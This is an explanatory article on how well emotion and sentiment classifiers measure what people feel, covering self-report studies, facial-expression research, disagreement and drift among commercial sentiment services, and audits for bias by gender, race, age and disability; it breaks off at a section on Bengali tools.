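Suppose a designer loses a contract to a rival and writes to her, "Congratulations, you earned it." The designer *feels* disappointed but *means to convey* goodwill. A stranger who sees the message *perceives* warmth, and the rival *feels* smug when she reads it. A score of "positive, 0.95" fits the goodwill, the warmth and the smugness, but not the designer's disappointment.

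Whether a system needs to measure perceived or felt emotion depends on its job. A tool that warns employees when an email sounds rude needs only the perceived emotion, so readers' ratings are the right standard. A chatbot meant to leave customers feeling better needs a measure of what they felt. The labels in most training data, including GoEmotions, record what readers perceived, and Amazon and Hume AI describe their scores in similar terms.

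Researchers usually find out what someone felt by asking them. Self-reports contain errors, but there is no better measure to check them against. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) point out in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* that bodily changes such as a rise in blood pressure don't reliably distinguish one emotion from another. Every test in this field therefore compares some people's judgements with other people's, and Barrett and colleagues think researchers should call the result agreement rather than accuracy. Still, people have some access to their own feelings that onlookers lack.

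### Text and the writer's own report

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 American social media users to upload posts from the past year and tick every emotion they thought each post expressed. They chose from the 27 emotions in GoEmotions plus "neutral". For each of the 729 posts, the researchers recruited six other people to do the same. Three matched the post's author in age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labelled the same screenshots.

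Neither the people nor the models did well. Cohen's kappa against the authors' labels ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. The table gives averages over all the emotions, using the majority vote of each group of labellers.

| Who labelled the posts | Share of the author's emotions they found | Share of their labels the author had also chosen |
|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 29% | 38% |
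| People different from the author | 24% | 36% |
| Five language models | 50% | 38% |

The models identified more of the writers' emotions than people did, but their labels were no more likely to be correct than people's. Giving the models the writer's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference.

Some of these errors are harmless. Ticking "excitement" when the author ticked "joy" counts as an error, but a company might not care about the difference. Some authors also seem to have labelled their posts carelessly, and the researchers kept those labels because they couldn't check them. Other errors are more serious. People and models did best when the author more or less named the feeling, with words like "happy" or "thank you". They did badly on a post introducing a pet dove called Toki, which its owner had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. They also struggled with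 Reddit comments shown without the surrounding conversation, and with emotional-sounding posts that the author had marked as neutral.

The people who wrote the posts reported what the posts expressed, which may differ from what they felt. A miserable person who posted a cheerful holiday photo could correctly tick "joy". So most of the disagreement must have arisen during labelling, and any gap between feeling and expression would add to it. The models date from 2023 and 2024. Current ones may well do better, particularly if a developer also supplies the rest of the conversation, but no model can recover from a text what the writer left out.

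*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) studies a setting closer to the call centre, customer-service chats run with the Wizard of Oz technique, in which a hidden person plays the part of an automated system. Participants reported their own emotions, and three outside annotators labelled the same conversations. Agreement between participants and annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Annotators labelled some messages neutral where participants reported annoyance. A frustration trigger trained on those labels would learn to miss some annoyed customers.

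Older tools count words instead of relying on annotators' readings. The best known, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), calculates how many of a text's words appear on lists such as "positive emotion". In *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window…*, Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019) compared such counts with how young adults in four studies reported feeling throughout the day. The emotion words in their Facebook posts did not predict how they felt, and how they felt did not predict the words. When the researchers simulated larger and larger samples, significant relationships eventually appeared, but they were in the wrong direction in three of the six models. Judges' ratings of the emotion in the same posts did consistently predict how the writers felt, so the posts contained information that the word lists missed.

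Sun, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *The Language of Well-Being*, ran a similar test on everyday speech. Their main analysis covered 185 university students who wore a small recorder that captured 30-second snippets of their conversations. The students also reported their emotions four times a day for a week. Across 1,579 matched observations, LIWC's emotion scores had no significant relation to changes in how a student felt. The number of words a student spoke was a better predictor of positive emotion, with a standardized coefficient of 0.20. For observers who listened to the recordings, the coefficient was 0.37 for positive emotion but only 0.16 for negative emotion.

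These results are evidence against word lists but only weak evidence against Google's or Microsoft's classifiers, which learned from examples of whole texts. The human judges are a better guide to what such classifiers could achieve, because developers train classifiers to imitate people like them. The judges' agreement with self-reports was moderate at best, even though Sun's listeners could hear laughter and tone of voice, which a text classifier can't. Agreement was weakest for negative emotion, perhaps because people hide it more, and negative emotion is what a call centre most wants to detect.

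### How often the expected face appears

Many people believe that each basic emotion has its own facial expression, such as a scowl for anger, a smile for happiness or a pout for sadness. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020) note in *The emotion–facial expression link* that developers of several recognition tools assumed a link between feeling and face while researchers were still debating it.

Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence on how often people make the expected face when they feel each of six emotions, and how rarely they make it when they don't (specificity). The largest analysis they cite combined 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 19% of emotional events, with a range from 15% to 25% across the emotions. The intensity of the expression correlated at 0.32 with measures of the emotion. These results are stronger than chance would produce,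 but people usually did not make the expected face.

There was no overall figure for specificity, because most of the studies didn't report how often a facial expression appeared when the emotion was absent. Without that number, we can't tell how likely a scowl is to mean anger. Suppose people scowl in 25% of their angry moments, the figure Barrett gave in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), and are angry in 10% of the moments a camera records. If they scowl in 2% of the other moments, 58% of scowls come from anger. If they scowl in 10% of the other moments, because they are concentrating or the sun is in their eyes, only 22% do. In both cases, a system that relies on scowls misses three-quarters of angry moments.

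Smiles depend heavily on social interaction, even the *Duchenne smile*, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes and which psychologists have long thought is a spontaneous sign of real happiness. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. In one, 8 of 55 winners gave a Duchenne smile, all during a social interaction, and in the other 25 of 119 did. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' own reports of happiness did. People can also produce a Duchenne smile on purpose when they aren't happy.

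People make faces closer to the expected ones when researchers ask them to pose an emotion, so a classifier tested on posed pictures will probably look better than it would on people going about their day. But even deliberate expressions vary a lot. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examines photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately consistent and distinctive faces. Viewers also judged the same photographs differently once they had read the scenario, and a system given only a cropped face lacks that context.

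Researchers disagree about how to interpret numbers like these. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 in studies that coded the complete predicted expression, muscle by muscle, and concluded that no meaningful association exists. A comment on their paper, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), replies that the association in their data is substantial, as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology.

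Both sides have a point, because an effect can be large by the standards of social psychology and still be of little use for judging one person. If expression and feeling both follow a bell curve, the correlation of 0.32 means that someone whose expression is more intense than the median has a 60% chance of feeling the emotion more strongly than the median, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

### Expressions as blends

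The psychologists Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner, with two colleagues, replied to Barrett's review in the same journal with *Mapping the Passions*. They argue that studies using six stock faces don't test what expression can reveal, because people distinguish dozens of emotions in the face, body and voice, and many expressions blend several of them. If someone gives an embarrassed smile after a telling-off at work, a study looking for a scowl or a pout would count it as a failure, though a colleague might read the smile correctly. *Semantic Space Theory*, a summary of this research programme, describes emotion as blends of 20 or more kinds of feeling without sharp boundaries between them.

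If they are right, developers should measure many dimensions of perceived expression and use large samples to work out which feelings go with them. This is a good answer to the 19% figure, which concerns only the stock faces. It doesn't establish whether richer measurements can identify what people feel, which the same group later tested in a large experiment.

Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching 2,185 short videos of things such as births, funerals, accidents and practical jokes. Viewers chose from 34 emotions to describe how each video made them feel. Human raters and a neural network scored the faces, and a statistical model used those scores to predict the feelings a video evoked. Cowen, the lead author, works at Hume AI, which sells such scores.

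When enough viewers' faces were averaged together, the predictions correlated with the average reported feelings at 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. With a single recording, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.14. Even these lower figures measure how well one face predicted the *average* viewer's feelings, not those of the person on camera. Cowen and colleagues leave open how accurately a face predicts its owner's feelings, because they couldn't tell how consistently people report them. They found that people's own faces predicted their reports better than other people's faces did, and that about 70% of the variation in feeling that expressions explained was specific to the individual.

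The experiment's conditions made faces more likely to match feelings. Some people in a pilot study had said they were holding back their reactions, so the researchers told participants to use their faces expressively and to react in a way that would let others understand their feelings. The experiment therefore shows how well faces track feelings when people are trying to communicate them, which no one asks shoppers or video callers to do.

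The results also limit how finely a face score can distinguish feelings. Viewers in both languages reported at least 21 distinct kinds of emotion, and the model could use faces to distinguish at least 12. It merged joy with relief, and sadness with anger. Google's text score can't separate sadness from anger either. With more data, the model may separate more emotions, but Hume AI's product returns 48 facial expressions, many more than this experiment could connect to distinct feelings.

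*Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, published in December 2025, uses Cowen and Keltner's earlier work as a case study of how methods shape the number of emotional dimensions researchers find. Cowen and Keltner gathered their 2,185 videos by searching for 34 emotions chosen in advance, then offered viewers those 34 words to describe their feelings. Barrett and others have suggested that the statistical method also favored the categories the researchers started with. The number of dimensions matters a lot for theories of emotion, but it matters less to a developer, as long as each score corresponds to a feeling that is relevant to the product.

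Differences between countries are a more practical problem. A model trained on American faces had a correlation of only 0.01 with Japanese viewers' feelings. When the researchers rescaled expressions to each country's own average and spread, the correlation rose to 0.67. People in both countries moved their faces in similar ways, but expressions of joy, amusement and disgust were over 60% more pronounced in North America and Europe. The Japanese sample had only 61 people, so the exact figures may not hold up. Still, a threshold for "happy" set on American customers would probably miss many happy Japanese customers.

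### Averages and individuals

The best case for these scores comes from averages over very large groups. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared over a billion tweets from 1,208 US counties with 1.7 million answers to Gallup's well-being survey. Scores from methods that learned from data consistently correlated with the survey results in the right direction. The most accurate method, which learned directly from counties' tweets and survey results, reached correlations between 0.51 and 0.64. None of the other learned methods beat a sentiment model trained on labelled sentences, which is the method closest to a commercial classifier. No method predicted worry well. Reweighting the samples to match the population changed the pattern little, and models built on tweets from 2012 and 2013 worked almost as well on data from 2015 and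 2016.

Some word counts failed badly as measures of well-being. Counties that used more of LIWC's positive words had lower life satisfaction, with a correlation of −0.21. Three words, "lol", "love" and "good", made up about a quarter of the positive words used, and people used them more in counties with lower incomes and lower well-being. Removing those three changed the correlation between positive words and happiness from −0.13 to 0.13.

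The learned methods succeeded partly because they used more than emotional language. People in prosperous places write more about "taxes" and "mortgages", for example, and a model trained on county data can learn that association even though the words sound gloomy. When Jaidka and colleagues controlled for income and education, most of the correlations shrank considerably, though some learned methods still explained part of the differences in happiness. This may not matter to a government that wants a cheap estimate of well-being between surveys, but it would matter to someone who used the same model to steer a chatbot, because getting people to talk about their mortgages doesn't make them happier.

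The researchers also tested the methods on 2,321 individual Facebook users who had answered the same survey questions. LIWC's positive words correlated with the users' well-being at 0.04, and the learned methods stayed below 0.25. By the same bell-curve calculation as before, a correlation of 0.25 would give a user who scores above the median a 58% chance of above-median well-being.

A small example shows why a score can be good for averages and poor for individuals. Suppose true frustration runs from 0 to 10, and a classifier adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2. A company transfers callers who score above 7. It hears from 10,000 callers whose true frustration is 5 and another 10,000 whose true frustration is 8. The standard error of each group's average score is

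$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{10{,}000}} = 0.02$$

so the company learns almost exactly how frustrated each group is. But it also transfers about 1,600 of the calmer callers, because 16% of the errors are larger than +2. And it leaves about 3,100 of the frustrated callers where they are, because 31% of the errors are below −1. In the average, a score that is too high for one caller makes up for a score that is too low for another. The transfers don't work like that. Sending a calm caller to the complaints team does nothing for the furious one still in the queue.

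Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors either, as the trouble with "lol" and "love" shows. Among individuals, positive words correlated weakly with higher well-being. Among counties, averaging a billion tweets removed most of the random error, but regional habits of speech remained and made the correlation negative.

A company can reduce the random error for one customer by averaging several readings. With 16 independent readings, the standard deviation in the example falls from 2 to 0.5. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of that person's habits, so someone who is always curt will always look annoyed. Comparing people with their own usual level helps. Sun and colleagues found that listeners were fairly good at telling when a student felt more positive than usual (0.37) but much worse at telling which students felt more positive on average (0.13). Differences in how students use a rating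 scale may explain part of the gap. A fixed threshold on a frustration score compares callers with one another, and a company hearing from someone for the first time doesn't know their usual level.

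## Whether commercial tools agree with one another

Sending the same texts to several services and comparing their labels is faster and much cheaper than asking customers how they feel. If Google's and Amazon's services both measure sentiment, their labels should mostly match. Such agreement would be evidence of convergent validity, though only weak evidence if the services were trained on similar examples.

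Agreement and accuracy are linked by simple arithmetic. If one tool labels a share $a$ of texts correctly and another a share $b$, both must be right about at least

$$a + b - 1$$

of the texts, so they agree on at least that many. Two tools that are each 95% accurate agree on at least 90%. The rule doesn't work in reverse, since two tools can agree on every text and be wrong about all of them. If each text has one right label, disagreement proves that somebody is wrong, but not who.

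### Four services on news and film reviews

*Engineers, Aware! Commercial Tools Disagree on Social Media Sentiment* (Jung, Salminen and Jansen, 2022) compared sentiment analysis services from Microsoft, IBM, Google and Amazon. The texts were 5,880 stories from a large news organisation, 60,000 comments on its stories from four social media platforms, and 15,000 film reviews from IMDB, half positive and half negative. All four services gave the same label to 48.1% of the texts compared. The figure was 46.6% for the news stories and comments, and 85.4% for the film reviews.

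Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, was 0.48 for the news data and 0.82 for the reviews. It was only 0.20 for the news stories without the comments. IBM and Microsoft agreed most often on the news data (0.55), and Amazon and Google least often (0.40).

The result for film reviews is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers left out every text that Microsoft or Amazon labeled "mixed", a label the other two services don't offer. That removed 85% of the film reviews, presumably including most of those that contained both praise and complaint. The four services agreed on 1,902 of the remaining reviews, or 13% of the original 15,000. Jung and colleagues also point out that vendors may have trained their models on these reviews, which are public.

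The mixed label also explains Microsoft's low accuracy. IBM's service matched the reviewers' own verdicts on 84.6% of all 15,000 films, Google's on 78.4%, Amazon's on 63.3% and Microsoft's on 14.9%. Microsoft's service labeled 83% of the reviews mixed, probably because most film reviews contain both positive and negative sentences. When it chose positive or negative, it was right about 90% of the time, though those reviews were probably easier to classify.

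### Neutral and extreme labels

The services differ in how readily they call a text neutral. These are their labels for the 3,346 news stories that the organisation posted on Twitter:

| Service | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 21.7% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 39.7% | 49.0% | 11.3% | – |
| Microsoft | 54.2% | 33.1% | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| Google | 64.1% | 16.9% | 19.0% | – |

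Across all the news data, Amazon used the neutral label 1.56 times as often as the average of the four services. Google assigned 1.18 times the average number of negative labels and 1.14 times the average number of positive ones. IBM and Microsoft stayed close to the average. On the film reviews, Amazon and Google both used the neutral label more than average. IBM and Microsoft almost never used it, which was correct because every review was positive or negative.

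Google's lean towards the extremes comes partly from how the researchers converted its scores into labels. They counted any score above 0 as positive and any score below 0 as negative, so a score of 0.1 became "positive". With the threshold of 0.25 that Google suggests, more of its labels would have been neutral.

Jung and colleagues call these tendencies biases, but they measured each service against the average of the four, so the outlier could be right. A calm news report of a terrible flood could be labeled "neutral" for its prose or "negative" for the event it describes. Burnham (2024) argues that "sentiment" conflates several variables, including emotional tone and opinion. If so, two services could disagree about the report because they measure different constructs, and improving each at its own task wouldn't make them agree.

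To find out which texts cause disagreement, Jung and colleagues trained a model to distinguish texts on which all four services agreed from texts on which only two did, and it was right 70.9% of the time. The most useful features were the amount of emotional language, the overall emotional tone, adjectives, swearing, and how many of the words appeared in LIWC's dictionary. The top 20 also included the words "good" and "love", which had both contributed to LIWC's errors in the study of US counties. Jung and colleagues suggest that the services interpret such language differently because its meaning depends on context, as when swearing is affectionate. If so, the services disagree most about emotional language, which they were built to interpret.

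### Six services on airline tweets

In *A Comparison of Commercial Sentiment Analysis Services* (2023), Ermakova, Fabian and colleagues compared the same four services, and two from smaller companies, Lexalytics and MeaningCloud, with human labels on 13,519 tweets about US airlines. They ran the tests in November 2020 and left out tweets whose human labels were too uncertain, which should have made the task easier.

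| Service | All tweets labelled correctly | Negative tweets found | Neutral tweets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 79.2% | 87.9% | 44.9% |
| Google | 73.4% | 77.3% | 48.2% |
| Amazon | 68.5% | 61.4% | 77.4% |
| Microsoft | 61.8% | 57.7% | 59.0% |
| MeaningCloud | 52.6% | 45.5% | 50.3% |
| Lexalytics | 51.8% | 43.9% | 77.6% |

About 63% of the tweets were negative, so a program that called every tweet negative would have beaten three of the six services. A company using these labels to find complaints would have missed about one in eight with IBM and more than half with Lexalytics. Amazon again used "neutral" disproportionately, and often mistakenly, since human annotators labeled only 40% of those tweets neutral. Ermakova and colleagues had counted Amazon's "mixed" labels as neutral when neither positive nor negative sentiment dominated, which may account for some of those errors.

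The best service also depends on the text. When Ermakova and colleagues tested Google and MeaningCloud again in July 2022, Google was ahead by 16 points on the airline tweets but behind by 8 on a sample of 20,000 general tweets.

Jung and colleagues suggest using several services and taking a majority vote. This works well if the services make independent errors. With two possible labels and three services that are each 80% accurate, the majority would be right 89.6% of the time:

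$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

If all three make the same mistakes, the vote is still only 80% accurate. Jung and colleagues mention an earlier comparison of research tools in which four rated an Air France crash as positive, so a vote among those four would have been unanimous and wrong. In their own study, 3.1% of the unanimous labels for film reviews were wrong, even though the comparison had left out the mixed reviews.

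### How the vendor can decide the action

Suppose an internet provider's chatbot can answer complaints about an outage either by explaining what broke and when the connection will return, or by apologising and offering a voucher. The company tries each answer on ten customers and scores their replies as +1 for positive, 0 for neutral and −1 for negative. The replies and scores are invented.

| Customer's reply | After the explanation | After the voucher | Vendor A | Vendor B |
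|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Brilliant, thank you!" | 3 | 5 | +1 | +1 |
| "So no internet until six." | 7 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| "I don't want a voucher, I want my internet." | 0 | 5 | −1 | −1 |

For the same customer statements, vendor A's scores for the explanation average 0.3 and vendor B's average −0.4, while both vendors' scores for the voucher average 0. Training would therefore favor the explanation with vendor A and the voucher with vendor B.

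The vendors agree on 13 of the 20 replies. If vendor B had called only four of the seven terse replies negative, the vendors would agree on 16, but the explanation would average −0.1 and the voucher would still win. The result reverses because every disagreement is about a reply to the same answer. Random disagreements would mostly cancel out over many customers. Czarnek and Stillwell's *Two is better than one* draws the same distinction for lists of emotion words, where differences between lists may not matter if they are only noise.

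Vendor A could be wrong. "So no internet until six" could come from a customer who is satisfied with a clear answer or quietly furious, and the company would have to ask some of these customers to find out.

### When a service changes

A company can face the same reversal without changing vendors. When Ermakova and colleagues rescored the airline tweets after 20 months, Google's accuracy had fallen from 73.4% to 68.9%. Google's label had changed for 1,090 tweets, all from negative to neutral. The change made 835 correct labels wrong and corrected 239, while the other 16 were wrong both times. MeaningCloud's accuracy rose slightly, from 52.6% to 53.3%, but 345 of its labels changed, and more than half of those were wrong both times.

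A company that sent every tweet scoring below −0.25 to its complaints team would have caught about 773 of every 1,000 negative tweets in November 2020 and 677 in July 2022, without changing its own software. Its chart of customer opinion would have shown fewer complaints, and a manager might have wrongly credited the complaints team for the drop.

Jung and colleagues also repeated their test on the news data 16 months after their original run in December 2019. Only 70.3% of the labels were the same. IBM's service kept 96.1% of its labels, Amazon's 68.8%, Google's 62.2% and Microsoft's 54.2%. Much of Microsoft's change came from a new label it had added in the meantime.

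Changes like these are common, but they don't affect every kind of text. In *Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) tested commercial services for speech, sentiment and facial emotion on the same data a year apart. Accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of 36 combinations of service and dataset. Amazon's sentiment service improved on three collections of reviews and got worse on the fourth.

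*HAPI*, a follow-up by Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), found that about 10% of Amazon's labels for IMDB reviews had changed while its accuracy moved by only about one point, because new errors had replaced old ones. Even where the labels stayed the same, Amazon's confidence moved by about 8 points on average, enough to change whether a trigger with a fixed threshold fires. The labels for facial emotion barely changed. Google's accuracy on four collections of reviews was identical in 2020, 2021 and May 2022, so the change that Ermakova and colleagues found in July 2022 either came after May or didn't affect reviews. A vendor's stability on public reviews is therefore a poor guide to its stability on a company's own messages.

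If the score is a reward, an update in the middle of training changes what the system is being trained to do, and the developer may not notice. Suppose the internet provider has trained its chatbot on vendor B's scores until it always offers the voucher, and vendor B then updates its model to score like vendor A's. The chatbot's average reward stays at 0, because the two models agree about every reply to the voucher. The explanation would now earn more, but the chatbot no longer gives it, so it receives none of the terse replies whose scores would reveal the change.

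A company can catch such a change by keeping a fixed set of messages, including replies to answers its system no longer gives, and rescoring them regularly. Any difference in the output comes from the service, so the company needs human labels only to find out whether the new scores are better. It should compare individual labels and scores as well as overall accuracy, because overall accuracy alone would have missed most of the change in Amazon's service.

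### One set of stories, several emotion scores

Even with a single scoring tool, the result can depend on how a researcher combines the scores. Ryan Sangbaek Kim used 351,734 accounts of relationships from online discussions to test whether people write more elaborate stories when the emotion in them is stronger. The study appeared in *Acta Psychologica* as *Narrative complexity is weakly coupled with affective energy, not net valence, in relationship narratives*, and Kim explains the result in *Robust to Which Measure?* (2026), published on Research Communities by Springer Nature.

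Kim first measured emotion by the size of each story's net valence, in which positive and negative sentences cancel. Two other measures keep more of the emotion in each sentence. With $v_i$ for the valence of sentence $i$ and $n$ for the number of sentences, they are

$$\text{MAV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |v_i|, \qquad \text{RMS} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i^2}$$

If a story has one joyful sentence scored 0.8, one miserable sentence scored −0.8 and two neutral ones scored 0, its average valence is 0, its mean absolute valence (MAV) is 0.4 and its root-mean-square valence (RMS) is about 0.57.

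| Measure of emotion | Correlation with complexity | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Size of net valence | −0.061 | 0.37% |
| Mean absolute valence | 0.186 | 3.47% |
| Root-mean-square valence | 0.220 | 4.85% |

The first row suggests that complexity and emotion are almost unrelated, and the other two suggest a weak positive relationship. In a second post about the same stories on Research Communities by Springer Nature, another emotion score gives a correlation of 0.009. All of these relationships are weak, so the study is better evidence about measurement than about storytelling. It also doesn't compare vendors. *ANEST narrative–affect dataset (ANAD v1)* (Kim, 2026) describes emotion scores for these stories from VADER, a rule-based tool.

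Google's service presents the same choice, because praise and complaint cancel out in its score but add together in its magnitude. A chatbot trained to raise the score could learn to steer toward quite different conversations than one trained to raise the magnitude.

### General language models

The figures for the four large vendors describe their services between 2019 and 2022. Newer comparisons mostly test general language models, which vendors now recommend for much of this work. *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health* (2025) found that language models beat older methods on positive, neutral and negative posts in online health communities, though the best model varied by label. In *Comparison of commercial decoder-only large language models for multilingual sentiment analysis* (2025), ChatGPT was the most accurate of three commercial models in four of seven languages,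 and Claude in two.

*Can AI Read Between The Lines?* (2025) tested Microsoft's Azure service, ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and three versions of Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, on financial text and found that their accuracy differed significantly. The Copilot in Microsoft 365 did worse than the other language models, apparently because it used TextBlob, a Python library, while the desktop and web versions used a language model. Customers who asked Copilot for sentiment could therefore get results from different methods depending on which version they used.

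Newer models have since replaced the ones in these tests and may well be more accurate, which would make them agree more often. Two models that are each 90% accurate agree on at least 80% of texts. But two models can agree on 80% of texts and still favor different answers, as vendors A and B would have if B had called only four of the terse replies negative. Before using a score as a reward, a developer can run two models on the same replies and check whether they favor the same action.

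## Scores that change with the group a text mentions

If two services both give lower scores to any text that mentions a gay customer, comparing them with each other or with annotators who make the same error won't reveal it.

A *substitution audit* can detect whether scores change with the group a text mentions, even if nobody knows the right score. The auditor changes only the person or group in a sentence and checks whether the score changes. For example, "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking" should get the same sadness score if "my mom" is replaced with "my dad". A consistent difference between such pairs violates measurement invariance.

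### Running the audit

The auditor writes sentence templates with a blank for the person, then fills the blank from two matched lists, such as "my daughter" and "my son". The classifier scores every sentence, and the auditor subtracts one score from the other within each pair. With $\bar d$ for the average difference, $s_d$ for the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ for the number of pairs, the usual test statistic is

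$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose a classifier gives "My daughter feels devastated" a sadness score of 0.72 and "My son feels devastated" 0.70, a difference of 0.02. If the average difference across 144 such pairs is also 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.04, the paired $t$ statistic is 6. Chance alone would produce a value that large in fewer than one in ten million audits, even though the gap is only 2% of a scale from 0 to 1.

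A classifier with the same average difference but a standard deviation of 0.20 would have a $t$ of 1.2 and pass the test. Its scores would differ much more within many individual pairs, but these errors would mostly cancel. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, but they reuse a few templates and emotion words, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than $t$ implies.

### 219 competition entries

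The best-known test sentences come from *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018). Its Equity Evaluation Corpus has 8,640 sentences built from 11 templates. Seven templates include an emotion word, such as "furious", and the other four, such as "I saw ⟨person⟩ in the market", don't. The gender comparisons use first names and pairs such as "my aunt" and "my uncle". The race comparisons use first names associated with African Americans, such as Latisha, and with European Americans, such as Katie.

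The 219 entries tested came from 50 teams in a research competition on scoring emotion in tweets, and none were commercial products. The teams had to score the corpus without knowing its purpose, so they couldn't tune their systems to pass. Even with a strict threshold to allow for the large number of tests, 76% of the entries gave consistently different scores to sentences about the two genders, and 85% to sentences about the two races. The table shows the direction of the race differences.

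| What the entries scored | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Sadness | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Joy | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Positivity | 4 | 29 | 3 |

The gender results were more mixed. Of the 36 entries that scored positivity, 22 gave higher scores to sentences about women and 9 to sentences about men. Of the 46 that scored fear, 23 gave higher scores to sentences about men and 12 to sentences about women.

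The differences were small. Among entries with a significant gap, the average difference was at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and for race and positivity it was about 0.01. The largest difference for a single pair was 0.34.

An entry could pass this audit by showing no significant gender gap and still score paired sentences about women and men differently. On the four emotions, the paired scores differed by about 0.04 in one direction or the other for entries that passed, and by only 0.01 to 0.025 for entries with a significant gap. Most of the entries that passed were also poor at scoring real tweets, so a developer who picked a classifier because it passed could end up with a noisy one.

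Kiritchenko and Mohammad couldn't establish the cause, because the teams had used many different datasets, word lists and methods. But a simple word-based model trained only on the competition's tweets also had small gaps in scores between groups, so the tweets or their labels must cause some of the problem.

### Age and disability

*Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Díaz, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) tested 15 sentiment tools, most of them from academic research. It took 121 sentences about old people or old age from a community of older bloggers and compared how the tools labeled the originals and copies with "young" in place of "old". The "young" versions were 66% more likely to get a positive label rather than a neutral one. There was no significant difference in negative labels.

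That 66% needs some care. Tested one at a time, only four of the 15 tools gave significantly more positive labels to "young" sentences, though 121 pairs is a small sample for judging a single tool. The figure also comes from a regression with a separate adjustment for tools that learned from labelled examples, as commercial classifiers do. For those tools the estimate is

$$1.66 \times 0.59 \approx 0.98$$

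which is almost no effect. So the headline figure mainly describes tools based on word lists.

Classifiers trained on data can still score a text differently because of the group it mentions. Díaz and colleagues trained one on over a million tweets, and its average confidence that a sentence was positive was 0.587 for "young" sentences and 0.520 for "old" ones. When they removed the 13,781 tweets that contained either word and retrained it, the gap shrank from 0.067 to 0.006 and was no longer significant. Roughly 1% of the training data had therefore caused most of the gap. A vendor could try the same repair, but its customers can't because they don't have the training data.

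*Automated Ableism* (Venkit, Srinath and Wilson, 2023) tested how Google's commercial text service and three free tools score sentences that mention disability. One of the free tools, TextBlob, scored "My neighbour is a tall person" at 0 and the same sentence with "blind" instead of "tall" at −0.50. The researchers built 1,920 test sentences from ten templates and measured how much each kind of term changed the score compared with a sentence without one. Clinical terms such as "hearing loss" lowered the score of VADER, another free tool, by 0.25 on average.

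The disability terms lowered Google's score by only 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1. Venkit and colleagues count this as significant bias, and the drop is statistically significant. But ordinary adjectives, such as "new" and "big", lowered the score by 0.05, so the templates give little reason to think the service scores disability terms lower than other words. One of the clinical terms was "depression", and a sentence about a depressed child is sad for reasons unrelated to prejudice.

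Google did worse on real posts from Reddit and Twitter. When the researchers replaced "disability" or "disabled" with clinical terms, the average score was −0.09, compared with −0.03 for the ordinary adjectives. The gap of 0.06 is still small, but tests using only the templates would have missed it.

### Identity statements and Google's reply

In October 2017 a reporter for Motherboard (2017) typed short statements into Google's service. "I'm Christian" got a positive score, "I'm a Sikh" a more positive one, and "I'm a Jew" a slightly negative one. Being a dog was rated neutral and being homosexual negative. PinkNews' retest, *Google's new artificial intelligence bot thinks gay people are bad* (2017), got 0.1 for "I'm straight", −0.2 for "gay people" and −0.4 for "I'm homosexual". Engadget's retest, *Google's sentiment analysis API is just as biased as humans* (2017), got 0 for "I'm straight",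 −0.2 for "I'm gay" and −0.4 for "I'm homosexual".

Journalists looking for a problem chose these few sentences, so we can't tell from them how common such gaps were. But the gaps were much larger than the average gaps in the competition. With Google's suggested threshold of 0.25, a customer who wrote only "I'm homosexual" would have counted as clearly negative.

Google apologised and told Motherboard that it works to avoid bias but that "we don't always get it right". It promised to correct "this specific case" and improve its models more broadly. The computer scientist Ernest Davis told the same reporter that individual problems are easy to get around, but that it is very difficult to do so systematically.

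Motherboard also found that Google's service reliably scored names and genders as neutral, so an audit that only swapped Latisha for Katie would probably have found no bias. Scores also differed between words for the same group, such as "gay" and "homosexual". Motherboard pointed out that hate sites tended to write "Jew" where news sites more often wrote "Jewish", so a classifier can learn a negative association from the texts where a word appears.

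### Thirteen Bengali tools

Das, Guha and colleagues (2024), in *The "Colonial Impulse" of Natural Language Processing*, found that sentiment tools did not all err in the same direction, which makes the errors harder for a developer to correct. They audited 13 free Bengali tools with over 50,000 pairs of sentences that differed only in gender, religion or nationality. They counted a tool as biased if it showed a significant gap in at least eight of ten separate parts of the data.

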